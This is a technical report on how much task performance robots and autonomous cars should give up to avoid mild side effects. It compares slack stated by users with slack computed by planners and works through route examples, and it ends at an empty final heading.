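# How much task performance to give up to avoid side effects: choosing the slack

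## Background: a task, its side effects and the permitted loss

Robots, self-driving cars and other autonomous agents usually plan from a model of one task. A delivery robot's model covers distances, obstacles and the time each move takes, but rarely the things the robot might dirty or disturb on the way. Once the agent has information about such damage, it can often avoid some of it by doing the task a little worse, for example by taking a longer route or driving more slowly. The slack is the largest loss in task performance, measured from the best achievable, that the agent may accept to reduce side effects. The agent needs enough slack to avoid the damage, but it may fail at the task if the slack is too large. Methods for setting the slack range from asking the user to computing it, and they can give very different values.

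### The task as a Markov decision process

Most work on slack describes the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions with uncertain results. The main example of such a task in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) is a robot having to push a box across a room as quickly as possible.

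A *state* is everything the model includes about the situation at one moment, here the robot's position, whether it is pushing the box, and the kind of surface beneath it. The *actions* are the moves the robot can make. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend on nothing earlier. A *reward* is a score for each action in each state, and a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. For the box-pushing robot, each action has a cost of one unit of time. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, the value in the box-pushing experiments, a unit of time spent ten steps from now counts as about 0.6 of a unit.

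A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state. A randomised policy may choose among actions by chance. The task value of a policy π is the total discounted reward that it earns on average from the start state:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all random outcomes. V\* is the highest task value any policy can reach. For a task measured in costs, the same sum gives the expected discounted cost, and the best policy minimizes it.

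### Damage that the model leaves out

Now a rug lies between the box and its destination. The designer modeled everything that affects speed but overlooked the rug, so the robot's fastest policy is optimal under the model even though it dirties the rug by pushing the box straight across it.

The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines a negative side effect as an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones. It mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess through the house. It also gives the hypothetical example of an autonomous car, carefully tested for obeying traffic rules and yielding to pedestrians, that drives fast through puddles and soaks people on the pavement. These problems come from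 what the agent's model omits, and they can occur even when the goal is one people want, such as clean floors or a short journey. Designers cannot list every omission beforehand, partly because they do not know where the machine will be used and partly because users differ in what bothers them.

To plan around a side effect, the agent needs a number for how bad it is. The 2022 study keeps this penalty separate from the task reward. Pushing the box incurs a penalty of 10 over one type of surface, 5 over another, and none over the rest of the floor. The agent does not know these penalties at first. After deployment, it learns about them either from a person who approves or corrects its actions or from its own exploration. It then fits a model that predicts the penalty in new situations, and plans again. P(π) denotes the expected total penalty of a policy π.

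Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect avoidable if some policy completes the task without ever causing it. A robot may be able to get round a rug in the middle of the room, for example, but not one that covers the whole floor. They also restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous and that do not stop the agent from finishing its task. The method needs this restriction because it puts finishing the task ahead of avoiding damage.

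### Strict priority, and why it leaves so little room

Each policy now has two scores, its task value and its penalty. One way to combine them is a weighted sum, which requires somebody to decide how many seconds a dirty rug is worth. Another is a lexicographic order, which ranks policies by one score and uses the other only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before looking at the second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives the general definition, in which the first objective that differs settles the comparison. Even the smallest gain on the first objective therefore outweighs any gain on the second.

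Shakerinava and colleagues consider cases where a critical safety requirement comes first. Work on mild side effects puts the task first instead, which makes sense because the damage is minor. The 2022 study gives three reasons for this order. In the settings it covers, users care more about the task. The task and side-effect scores may also be in different units, such as minutes of pushing and the price of cleaning a rug. Finally, weights need a lot of tuning and do not guarantee how well the agent will still do its task. Because the approach puts the task first, it is unsuitable for safety-critical harm, as the survey acknowledges.

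Applied strictly, though, the ranking compares penalties only between policies that tie for the best task value, so the second objective has almost no influence. Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), pointed out that a subordinate criterion is useful only if the main one has several optimal solutions. They tested their method on tic-tac-toe, where the first criterion was to win or at least draw and the second was to finish quickly. Ties were common because a win counts the same however long it takes. Against opponents that moved at random at least part of the time, the learner with both criteria won in about 3.3 steps on average, compared with about 4.2 for a learner with only the first.

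Travel time is a much finer measure than win, draw or loss, so exact ties are rare. If the quickest path crosses the rug and the next quickest goes around it in one extra step, giving the task strict priority means taking the box over the rug, however bad the stain. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of two sets of policies, those that are optimal for the task and those that avoid side effects. In many problems, no policy belongs to both sets.

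### Slack

Slack makes the first set larger. Every policy whose task value lies within a stated distance of the best counts as good enough, and the penalty decides among those. Writing δ for the slack, with δ ≥ 0, the agent's problem is:

minimise P(π) over all policies π, subject to V\* − V(π) ≤ δ

With δ = 0, this is the strict order again. The limit applies to the whole policy's expected loss, measured from the start state, and δ is in the task's units, not the penalty's. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), by Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, uses the same constraint, averaged over the possible start states, but with a different objective. Its agent maximises task value under separate caps on how often side effects occur.

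The rest of this report uses one small example. In the start state, the robot chooses one of three routes, and it has no choices after that. Route A goes straight over the rug, B crosses a corner of it, and C goes around it. The costs are discounted totals.

| Route | Task cost | Side-effect penalty | Loss against the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 26 | 0 | 6 |

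The lowest achievable cost is 20. A slack of 0 therefore allows only A, and the robot incurs the full penalty of 30. A slack of 2 allows routes that cost up to 22, which are A and B, and the robot takes B because its penalty is lower. A slack of 6 raises the limit to 26, which allows all three routes, and the robot takes C and leaves the rug clean. Choosing between routes at random would not improve on any of these results.

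Slack sets a maximum loss, which the agent need not reach. If two policies within the slack have the same expected penalty, the method of Saisubramanian and colleagues picks the one that is better for the task. With a slack of 50, the robot would still choose C, which takes 26 units of time, and would not take longer just because the slack allows it. But the agent will use as much of the slack as it needs for any reduction in penalty, however small, so within that limit avoiding side effects in effect takes priority over the task. If B's penalty were 0.1 instead of 10, a robot with a slack of 6 would still choose C, taking four more units of time for almost no reduction in penalty.

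Suppose instead that the robot minimises a weighted sum, task cost plus w times the penalty. A weight below 0.1 selects A, a weight between 0.1 and 0.4 selects B, and a higher weight selects C. Weights can therefore select all three routes, and in this example they do no worse than slack. But a weight does not cap the loss in task performance. At w = 0.5 the robot would accept a detour of 15 units to remove a penalty of 30, and a detour of 150 to remove a penalty of 300. With a slack of 6, the expected loss is at most 6, however large the penalty. This cap matters to a user who, in an example from the 2022 study, would rather put up with some dirt on the rug than have the robot take ten times as long.

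### Where the idea came from

Ranked objectives are much older than slack. Dynamic programming, the recursive method behind most MDP planning, solves a many-stage problem as a chain of smaller ones, and it originally assumed a numerical objective. *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (Mitten, 1974) replaced the number with preference relations and gave conditions under which the recursion still finds the best sequence of decisions. *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (Sobel, 1975) extended the approach to problems with no final stage. Preference relations are more general than lexicographic order, but they opened the way to planning with several objectives without adding them together.

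In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from experience, a 1998 paper by Gabor and colleagues introduced a kind of tolerance. Their example is a hungry ass standing halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, so a greedy ass stays in the middle on guard and starves. As a compromise, they propose losing as few plates as possible while eating enough to stay alive. To get this from a lexicographic order that compares food first, they cap the food score at the amount needed to survive. All policies that keep the ass alive then tie on food, and the one that loses the fewest plates ranks highest.

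Like slack, this device creates ties on purpose, but its minimum value is fixed in advance, whereas the limit set by slack moves with the best achievable result. In the three-route example, a ceiling of 22 on the task cost permits the same routes as a slack of 2. If an obstruction then adds 5 to every route, the ceiling rules out all three, while a slack of 2 still selects B, now at a cost of 27. A fixed minimum is clearly right for the ass, because the amount of food it needs to survive does not depend on how much the best policy could obtain. The moving limit may be more sensible for a delivery robot when every route is worse than usual.

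Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduced the explicit slack variable in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015). They considered strict lexicographic order too rigid because it rules out even a minimal risk in exchange for a large saving, so they gave each objective its own permitted deviation from the optimum. They also let the ranking of objectives depend on the state. They tested the framework on route data from ten American cities, with a car that can drive itself only on main roads and highways. When the driver is attentive, travel time comes first, with a slack of 10 seconds that lets the planner favour roads where the car can take over. When the driver is tired, reducing fatigue comes first. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian build on the framework's algorithm in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025),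 for a car whose objectives are ranked differently on highways, in cities and in construction zones.

In these driving problems the designer knew all the objectives from the start. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, a three-page extended abstract by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), applied slack to unforeseen side effects in May 2020. A full conference paper, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, followed in July. The abstract uses the 2015 model with two objectives, the assigned task first and the learned penalty second, and a single slack on the task. Its experiments use a grid with puddles, where a fast move costs 1 and a slow one costs 2, so each puddle the agent crosses slowly uses up one unit of slack before discounting. Crossing a puddle fast incurs a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians are near. According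 to the abstract, the amount of slack to allow typically depends on how much the user minds the side effects.

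## The view that the user should state the acceptable loss

If the right slack depends on how much the user minds the side effects, the simplest way to set it is to ask the user. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this as the normal case in their 2022 study. A user might allow a delivery to arrive up to two minutes later than the fastest possible one, and the planner then looks for the least damaging policy within that limit.

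### Why ask the user

People who use a delivery robot know what a two-minute delay means to them, even if they know nothing about planning. If they state the delay they will accept, they do not have to convert stains, scratches and splashes into minutes, as they would with a weighted sum. Wray and colleagues think choosing weights is often too onerous, because a problem can have many reasonable compromises, which people find hard to visualise and compare. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that scoring task performance and side effects separately makes it easier for users to understand and control the trade-off.

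A stated slack also lets the user accept some damage, like the user in the 2022 study who prefers a dirty rug to a tenfold delay. Suppose the fastest push takes 20 seconds and one that keeps the rug clean takes 200. A user who allows 30 extra seconds rules out the clean route without having to say how bad a dirty rug would be. The robot still does its job, and it uses the extra time to dirty the rug as little as it can. By contrast, in a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that the 2022 study discusses, the agent stops working if it finds that side effects are unavoidable.

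Users also differ in how well they tolerate side effects. The 2022 study defines the penalty for a side effect as depending on both the agent's actions and the user's tolerance. A designer who fixes the slack before the agent reaches the user cannot know whether that user's rug is an heirloom or due for replacement.

A permitted deviation, or slack, can be easier to state than a fixed limit. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), compare the two for stochastic shortest path problems (SSPs), in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Setting a limit of 25 minutes for a trip requires some idea of what is achievable, while stating a slack does not. A fixed limit may also rule out every policy. Miura and colleagues prove that a slack leaves at least one policy, for any number of ranked objectives,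 if some policy is certain to reach the goal and every policy that might never reach it has infinite cost on the first objective.

Setting a fixed limit can require solving another problem first, as in one of Miura and colleagues' test problems, a search-and-rescue mission. The original version capped fuel at half of what the vehicle would use if the plan minimized only rescue time, so somebody had to solve for the fastest rescue before setting the cap. Miura and colleagues describe the idea that a deviation is easier to state as an assumption that suits some problems, especially those without a clear budget in advance. Their experiments measure planning quality and speed, not which kind of limit users find easier to state.

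### Ten seconds of travel time

Any driver could understand the slack in Wray and colleagues' example of a semi-autonomous car. The car can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. At each intersection, the policy chooses the next road and, where the road allows it, whether to turn on the self-driving mode. The time penalty is the seconds spent on the road, plus 5 seconds for traffic lights, turns and slow traffic. The fatigue penalty is proportional to driving time when a tired driver is driving manually, and close to zero otherwise.

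Fatigue matters even for a driver who sets out fresh, because an attentive driver in the model has a 0.1 probability of becoming tired at each move. The probability of still being attentive after ten moves is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A route with long self-driving stretches therefore lowers expected fatigue from the start.

The following invented routes show what the ten seconds do.

| Route | Travel time | Time at the wheel |
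|---|---|---|
| Direct | 600 s | 600 s |
| Main road | 608 s | 300 s |
| Highway loop | 900 s | 290 s |

For an attentive driver, travel time comes first. Under strict priority, the car would take the direct route, because saving eight seconds would outweigh five minutes of extra work at the wheel. A slack of 10 seconds raises the travel time limit to 610 seconds, so the car takes the main road.

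When the driver is tired, fatigue comes first, and Wray and colleagues say the car should then prefer self-driving roads with no slack, for safety. In the example, the car takes the highway loop, which adds almost five minutes to the trip and spares the driver ten seconds at the wheel. The stated slack of 10 seconds does not prevent this, because each slack in the 2015 model belongs to an objective, and this one limits the loss of travel time only when other objectives rank below travel time. A driver who has stated only that number has not said how long a detour may be when fatigue comes first. If the driver also allowed a slack of 10 seconds on time at the wheel, the car would return to the main road.

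This arrangement lets the effective slack vary with the situation. Wray and colleagues give the example of a factory that puts quality first, with no slack, at critical stages of production. At less important stages it puts cost first, with some slack to improve time and quality. In their experiment, on a map of streets near Boston Common, the policy took more direct roads for an attentive driver and longer roads where the car could drive itself for a tired one. The planner can thus use a number in everyday units, but the researchers chose the ten seconds themselves, so the experiment gives no evidence that drivers would choose the same number.

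In the 2015 model, somebody has to divide the states into groups by hand and give each group its ordering. Rustagi and colleagues later derived the ordering from a *context*, which depends on features of the surroundings, and allowed the rewards to change with it. They also rank the contexts, so a place that belongs to two contexts follows the higher-ranked one. In their version of the driving problem, a taxi has three objectives, which are to drop passengers off quickly, use roads where it can drive itself, and limit potholes. Drop-off time normally comes first, but limiting potholes takes priority where the taxi would drive a passenger over them.

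Switching between orderings can trap the taxi in a loop, because the policy for one context can send it back to a place that the policy for another has just moved it away from. Rustagi and colleagues detect such loops and replan for the less important contexts. When given the contexts, their method reached the goal in every trial. A version of the 2015 method adapted to several contexts reached it in 89% of taxi trials and 28% of warehouse robot trials. The new method can also infer the contexts from ten example trips by an expert, so people don't have to label them, but the taxi then reached its goal only 63% of the time.

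Rustagi and colleagues' model has no slack. In the self-driving context, where self-driving roads rank first and drop-off time second, a small gain in self-driving travel outweighs any delay to the passenger. A user can therefore say which objective matters more in each place, but not how much of it to give up. Slack could probably be restored, because they solve each context with the 2015 algorithm, which accepts it. The user would then have to set two slacks for three objectives, since the lowest-ranked one needs none. A taxi with separate slacks in each of three contexts would need six.

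### What users say they would accept

Saisubramanian's conference talk *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2021) reports a survey that bears on slack. The researchers gave a preliminary questionnaire to 500 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. They then invited 300 of these people to complete two surveys, one about a robot vacuum cleaner and one about an autonomous car. Each survey received 183 valid responses. The vacuum cleaner sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The car drove fast through potholes, which made the ride bumpy, and braked harshly at stop signs.

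The researchers asked how much people would tolerate the side effects (low, medium or high), how the side effects affected their trust, and whether they would help the system avoid them. They also asked whether people would accept a limited loss in performance, such as a longer route. Tolerance varied with severity. People would put up with mild to moderate side effects but wanted the system to minimise them. They were willing to help, and giving feedback was the simplest way to do so. Saisubramanian says people were generally willing to accept a longer route, and more so for the car. She attributes this to human drivers already taking longer routes to avoid bumpy roads.

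The last answer supports the premise of slack, that people will trade some performance for less damage, but it does not give an amount. Someone who accepts a longer route may mean one extra minute or twenty, and respondents to an online survey do not have to sit through the delay. The difference between the two machines also suggests that a person's slack for one would poorly predict their slack for the other.

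A user's tolerance of damage is separate from the performance loss they would accept to avoid it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, report that about 77% of the people in their user study would tolerate the household robot's side effect. This fits the argument that users may prefer some dirt to a long delay, but a person can tolerate a wet wall and still gladly wait a minute for a dry one. The paper's method, in which people rearrange the surroundings to reduce damage, accordingly uses two thresholds, one for lost performance and one for remaining harm.

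### Who is the user?

In the survey, the same person would bear both the delay and the damage, because the wall would be in the respondent's home and the respondent would be sitting in the car. In other settings, the delay and the damage fall on different people. For a robotic taxi, the engineer who designs it, the company that operates it, the passenger, or the pedestrian standing beside a puddle could set the slack.

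The literature is not consistent on who states the acceptable loss. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein distinguish the person who judges the side effects from the agent's designer, and assume that this person is typically the user. In the 2015 driving experiments, the researchers supplied the slack. Rustagi and colleagues note that decisions about which objective comes first often depend on experts' subjective input and have significant ethical implications.

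Each candidate has some claim to set the slack. The designer understands the planner but does not know the place or its customs. The company pays for delays across its whole fleet, so it has a reason to keep the slack low. The passenger can best judge how much arriving late matters, and the pedestrian can best judge how bad it is to be soaked but has no access to the settings.

This raises a fairness objection, because whoever sets the slack may bear the delay while other people bear the harm. Including harm to bystanders in the penalty only partly answers the objection, because a higher penalty changes which harms the slack is used to avoid but does not increase the slack. In the grid with puddles from the 2020 abstract, each slow crossing uses up one unit of slack before discounting. Suppose a car must cross five puddles, two of them near pedestrians, where a splash has a higher penalty.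 With a slack of 3, it slows down for both pedestrians and for one other puddle. With a slack of 1, it slows down for one pedestrian and splashes the other, however high the penalty is.

An agent can instead be made to give up more of its own reward when more is at stake for others. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, design such an agent for settings where other people use the same space after it has finished. At its last step, the agent's reward is

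α₁r₁ + γα₂F

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, γ is the discount factor, and F measures how well the others can do from the state the agent leaves behind. The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, set how much each part counts. With α₂ = 0, the agent ignores the others. In one test, such an agent left a fridge open after making a salad, which spoiled the ingredients and prevented the next person from making a meal.

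In a variant where F is the probability that someone else can still carry out a task, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues interpret α₂ as a budget, the amount of negative reward the agent will accept to keep that task possible. In their kitchen, every action has a reward of −1. With α₁ = 1 and no discounting, an agent with α₂ = 10 would take up to ten extra steps to preserve a task that it would otherwise certainly prevent. The agent can also have a separate coefficient for each person, or base its reward on the person who would be worst off. With separate coefficients, it will give up more reward when its actions would harm more people, whereas a slack of ten seconds stays the same whether one pedestrian or twenty are standing by the puddle.

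But these coefficients are weights, so they bring back the exchange rates that a stated slack was meant to avoid. Somebody also has to set them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues observe that an effect can be good for one agent and bad for another, so consulting the bystanders may not produce a single answer. Their experiments give a reason not to let the user guess on behalf of others. In two of the kitchen tests, the other agents' abilities differed from the acting agent's. Taking those abilities into account sometimes prevented harm that the acting agent caused when it assumed everyone was like itself.

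Supporters of user-stated slack can reply that the method covers only mild side effects, and that safety rules should deal with serious harm to third parties, whatever the passenger prefers. This is a good answer for injuries but a weaker one for splashed pedestrians. In their survey article, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe driving through puddles as significant enough to need attention but unlikely to justify withdrawing the car. For such cases, a city or an operator could require at least 20 seconds of slack per trip for avoiding harm to bystanders, and passengers could raise that number but not lower it. If the damage affects only the user's own rug, others have little reason to interfere.

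### Can users name a number in advance?

Another objection applies even when the user is the only person affected. The agent learns about side effects after deployment, so a user who states a slack at the start does not know what it will achieve. In the three-route example, suppose the robot always takes the same route. Raising the slack from 2 to 5 changes nothing, because the robot still crosses the corner of the rug. A slack of 6 would leave the rug clean, but a user who chose 5 has no way of knowing that.

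The user still faces the problem of different units. A user who chooses a slack of 6 instead of 2 accepts up to four extra units of time to remove a penalty of 10. The user does not need a general exchange rate between time and dirt, but has to compare them in this one case. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge in the survey article that the balance depends on the user's tolerance and is hard to strike when the task and the side effects have different units.

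The slack people state may also conflict with what they do. In the 2022 study by Saisubramanian and colleagues, one form of training teaches the agent about side effects by demonstrating an acceptable way to do the task. This worked less well when the demonstrated actions exceeded the slack, because the agent was not allowed to follow them. The study used a simulated expert and a calculated slack, but a real user could create the same conflict by allowing 10 seconds and then demonstrating a route that takes 30 seconds longer.

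With three or more objectives, the effects of a slack are even harder to foresee. Miura and colleagues tested a simulated racing car that ranked time first, smooth changes of velocity second and avoiding unsafe places third. More slack on time can make a smoother drive possible. The slack on smoothness is then measured from that smoother drive, which can leave fewer ways to avoid unsafe places. A user who allows more time could therefore make the car worse at avoiding them.

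The objection is weaker when the task itself sets a limit. A nurse waiting for a hospital robot may know, without seeing the alternatives, that a delivery can be two minutes late but not five, whatever the robot might dirty on the way. But the robot may use the full two minutes to reduce the dirt only slightly, so the nurse should name a delay that would be acceptable even for very little benefit.

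Many users have no such limit. Whether they would wait four more seconds depends on what the wait would prevent, so they can judge better once they know the alternatives. They could choose after seeing how much damage remains at each slack, or the planner could first compute the smallest loss that avoids all the damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues use the second approach in the 2022 study, where the user states a slack only if the computed one is more than they will tolerate or if no slack would avoid the damage.

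## The view that the slack should be computed as the smallest loss that avoids harm

The minimum sufficient slack is the smallest loss in task performance that lets the agent finish the task with no side effects. A planner can compute it if the harmful actions are known. In the 2022 study, Saisubramanian and colleagues do this by solving the task twice, once with all the agent's actions and once without the harmful ones.

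### The algorithm

The algorithm takes the agent's model of the task and a function N, which gives the probability that an action in a given state causes a side effect. It has four steps.

1. Solve the task while ignoring side effects, and record V\*, the best achievable value from the start state.
2. Disable every action in every state where N is above zero, by setting its transition probabilities to zero.
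3. Solve the task again with the remaining actions. If no policy can complete it, return infinity.
4. Otherwise, record the new best value V̂ and return the slack δ = |V\* − V̂|.

In the three-route example, the first solution is route A, at a cost of 20. Routes A and B both touch the rug, so the second step disables them. The second solution is route C, at a cost of 26, and the algorithm returns |20 − 26| = 6. The absolute value keeps the result positive when the task uses costs, as it does here.

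The calculation also accounts for discounting, which few users could do in their heads. Suppose a car makes a 20-move trip along a street and reaches puddles after 4, 9 and 14 moves. In the driving experiments, a fast move has a cost of 1 and a slow move a cost of 2, so crossing each puddle slowly adds 1. The discount factor of 0.95 reduces these additions to 0.81, 0.63 and 0.49. The minimum sufficient slack is their sum, about 1.93.

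### Why no smaller slack is enough

The policy from the second solution causes no side effects and its loss is exactly δ, so a slack of δ permits at least one harmless policy. Any other policy that completes the task without side effects never uses a disabled action, so it was available in the second solution and its value is at most V̂. Its loss is therefore at least V\* − V̂ = δ, and any smaller slack would exclude it. In the example, even a slack of 5.9 rules out route C.

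Saisubramanian and colleagues prove the same result by contradiction. If the returned slack were wrong, the planner would have missed an optimal solution or left a harmful action enabled, but the algorithm's steps rule out both. The result applies to a limit on the whole policy's expected loss, so it may not apply to a planner that divides the slack among individual states.

The proof depends on exact solutions. If the planner misses route C and settles for a clean route that costs 27, it returns a slack of 7, which is too much. If it misses route A in the first step, it takes 22 as the best cost and returns a slack of 4. If it later finds A, the limit falls to 24 and excludes C. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that the guarantee does not hold for approximate solutions, although the agent still reduces side effects as far as the resulting slack allows.

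The proof also assumes a single start state. Suppose half of the robot's trips begin on the far side of the rug, where the quickest route does no harm. The robot needs a slack of 6 on half of its trips and none on the rest. A slack of 3 is enough if it limits the average loss over all trips, but not if it limits the loss on each trip.

Each side effect must also come from a single action in a single state, because the algorithm needs a specific action to disable. Srivastava and colleagues study a car that causes a mild side effect only if it drives fast through puddles for more than 25% of its route. On a 20-move route with eight puddles, the car needs to slow down for three of them, which loses three units of task performance before discounting. The algorithm returns a slack of eight if the designer labels every fast crossing as harmful, and zero if the designer labels none of them because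 no single crossing does the damage. Adding a count of fast crossings to the state would solve this, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that such additions can make the task too hard to solve.

Teams of robots raise a similar problem. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (2024), by Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, describes robots that make a loud noise only when neighbours push boxes at the same time. No robot's action is harmful on its own, so there is nothing to disable in any one robot's model. A planner could apply the algorithm to the team's joint actions, but the result would not show how to divide the loss, such as which of two robots should wait. Choudhury and colleagues point out that several robots may be able to avoid a side effect by coordinating when one robot could not avoid it alone. They tested a range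 of slacks instead of computing one.

### The case for computing it

A computed slack adapts to the agent's environment. If the rug is moved, the length of the clean route changes, and rerunning the algorithm gives the new slack. A user who allowed 30 seconds for the old layout might now be allowing too little. The calculation also needs no exchange rate between dirt and time, because both values it compares are task values. If the agent can avoid all harm without losing any task performance, for example by choosing between two equally fast routes, the slack is zero.

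The computed slack is also no larger than full avoidance requires. This matters more when the side-effect model is unreliable than when it is correct. With a correct model, a robot with a slack of 50 still takes route C, because the planner breaks ties in favour of the task. But if the model later starts to predict damage on clean floors, that robot could take a detour of 50 units to avoid damage that would not occur, whereas a slack fixed at 6 would limit the loss to 6.

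In the tests in Saisubramanian and colleagues' 2020 conference paper, avoiding side effects entirely required a fairly small loss of task performance. The computed slack was within 15% of the expected task cost for most problems with avoidable side effects, and reducing the slack by up to 60% changed the average task cost only slightly. But these were small simulated problems, with five box-pushing layouts and five driving layouts on 15 × 15 grids. The slack needed could be far larger in a building with one narrow clean corridor.

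### Mild and severe harm count the same

The algorithm checks only whether an action can cause a side effect, not how large the penalty is. Routes A and B have penalties of 30 and 10, but the computed slack would still be 6 if the penalties were 3,000 and 0.1. The penalty depends on the user's tolerance but N does not, so a user who hardly minds a wet wall gets the same computed slack as one who would be furious about it.

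In the driving example, if pedestrians are standing beside only the first puddle, a slack of 0.81 is enough to slow down for them. The other 1.12 units of the computed slack allow slow crossings where nobody would be splashed. A designer who cares mainly about severe harm could disable only the severe actions. If only route A counts as severe, the algorithm returns 2 and the robot crosses the corner of the rug. But somebody then has to decide where severe harm begins, so the slack no longer follows from the problem alone.

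Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that a harmful action always causes its side effect, and say the method extends to uncertain side effects by using expected penalties. But the slack algorithm also disables any action with a nonzero probability of causing a side effect, so it treats a one-in-a-thousand risk of a stain like a certain stain. In the box-pushing tests by Srivastava and colleagues, each move has a 10% chance of sliding the robot into a neighbouring cell. Even if its path only ran along the rug's edge, the robot would have to keep the box at least one cell away from the rug or wrap it in a protective sheet, at a cost of 5 units, to rule out all damage.

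### The price of the last bit of damage

The algorithm gives up as much task performance as it takes to avoid side effects completely, even if a smaller loss would avoid almost all of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an example in which a slack of 50% of the best task value avoids all side effects, while a slack of 25% leaves an expected penalty of 3. If the fastest delivery takes 20 minutes, the larger slack allows 30 minutes and the smaller one 25, so the user waits up to five more minutes to remove 3 units of penalty. In the box-pushing tests, one push over the milder surface incurs a penalty of 5, so the extra wait would prevent less than one such push per trip. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a bad trade-off in many problems and that their algorithm does not optimise it.

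The three routes show the same pattern. The first two units of slack reduce the penalty from 30 to 10, or 10 per unit. The next four remove the remaining 10, or 2.5 per unit. If a chair blocks route C and the only other clean route costs 120, the computed slack jumps from 6 to 100, although the robot can still cross a corner of the rug at a cost of 22. If there is no other clean route, the slack is infinite.

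Sometimes the user wants to avoid harm entirely. One stain may ruin an heirloom rug, so a route that only reduces the penalty is hardly better than the worst one. The minimum sufficient slack is then the right amount, provided the delay is acceptable. For a doormat, most people would probably stop at a slack of 2.

### When the learned model is wrong

The proof takes N as given, but the agent has to learn about side effects after deployment. Before it receives any feedback, the agent in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), by Anand and Saisubramanian, assumes that none of its actions cause side effects, so the algorithm would return a slack of zero. Feedback then corrects this assumption, but the agent may still miss some side effects or mistake harmless actions for harmful ones.

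To see how they change the slack, add a fourth route D, which is clean and costs 32. The correct slack is still 6.

| Learned model | Routes disabled | Computed slack | Route taken | Actual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A, B | 6 | C | 0 |
| Misses the harm on B | A | 2 | B | 10 |
| Misses the harm on A | B | 0 | A | 30 |
| False alarm on C | A, B, C | 12 | D | 0 |

If an error changes the computed slack at all, a false alarm raises it by removing options from the second solution, and a missed side effect lowers it by keeping a harmful option available. Many errors have no effect. For instance, a false alarm on D leaves the slack at 6 because the robot would not use that route anyway.

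A larger slack does not correct a missed side effect. If the model treats B as harmless, a robot with a slack of 6 still takes B, because B is faster than C and appears just as clean. The user can at least see the dirty rug and complain. The false alarm on C is harder to notice, because the robot takes D, the floor stays clean, and the user has no reason to suspect that six units of the delay were unnecessary.

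#### How feedback causes these errors

Each way of collecting feedback tends to produce particular errors. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a lenient form of approval, in which a person objects only to severe harm. The agent then treats mild harm as harmless, so if B counts as mild, the computed slack falls to 2. When a person instead interrupts the agent and corrects its action, the agent assumes that every other action in that state is unacceptable. If someone stops the robot on its way to A and sends it along D, the robot therefore treats C as harmful too, and the slack rises to 12.

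Demonstrations can cause both kinds of error. The agent assumes its action is harmful wherever it differs from the demonstration, even if the person turned left out of habit. It learns nothing about places the demonstration never reaches. Comparisons can also cause both errors. Anand and Saisubramanian ask a person which of two actions is safer, and the agent marks the chosen action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable. If both are safe or both are unsafe, the choice is random. Comparing the harmful routes A and B would therefore mark one of them as acceptable, and comparing the clean routes C and D would mark one of them as unacceptable.

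The agent then generalises from this feedback, which can spread an error across the whole map. In the box-pushing tests, it predicts penalties from only whether it is pushing the box and what surface it is on. A few examples can teach it about every rug tile, but a false alarm about pushing on plain floor would also make it predict a penalty for every push on plain floor. The algorithm would then disable all of those pushes and could classify harm as unavoidable.

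Missing features have a similar effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested cars that predicted side effects from speed alone, without information about puddles or pedestrians, and these cars were worse at avoiding side effects. If such a car's model classified all fast driving as harmful, the algorithm would make it drive slowly the whole way. On the 20-move street, the computed slack would rise from 1.93 to 12.83, the full cost of the fast trip.

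Even a model that has learned the correct general pattern may not predict a penalty of exactly zero for harmless actions. The 2022 study predicts penalties with a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. If a few trees wrongly expect damage, the average is slightly above zero, and a test that requires exactly zero would disable the action. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold below which a predicted penalty counts as zero. Anand and Saisubramanian avoid choosing one by having the forest classify each action as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.

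#### How serious the problem is

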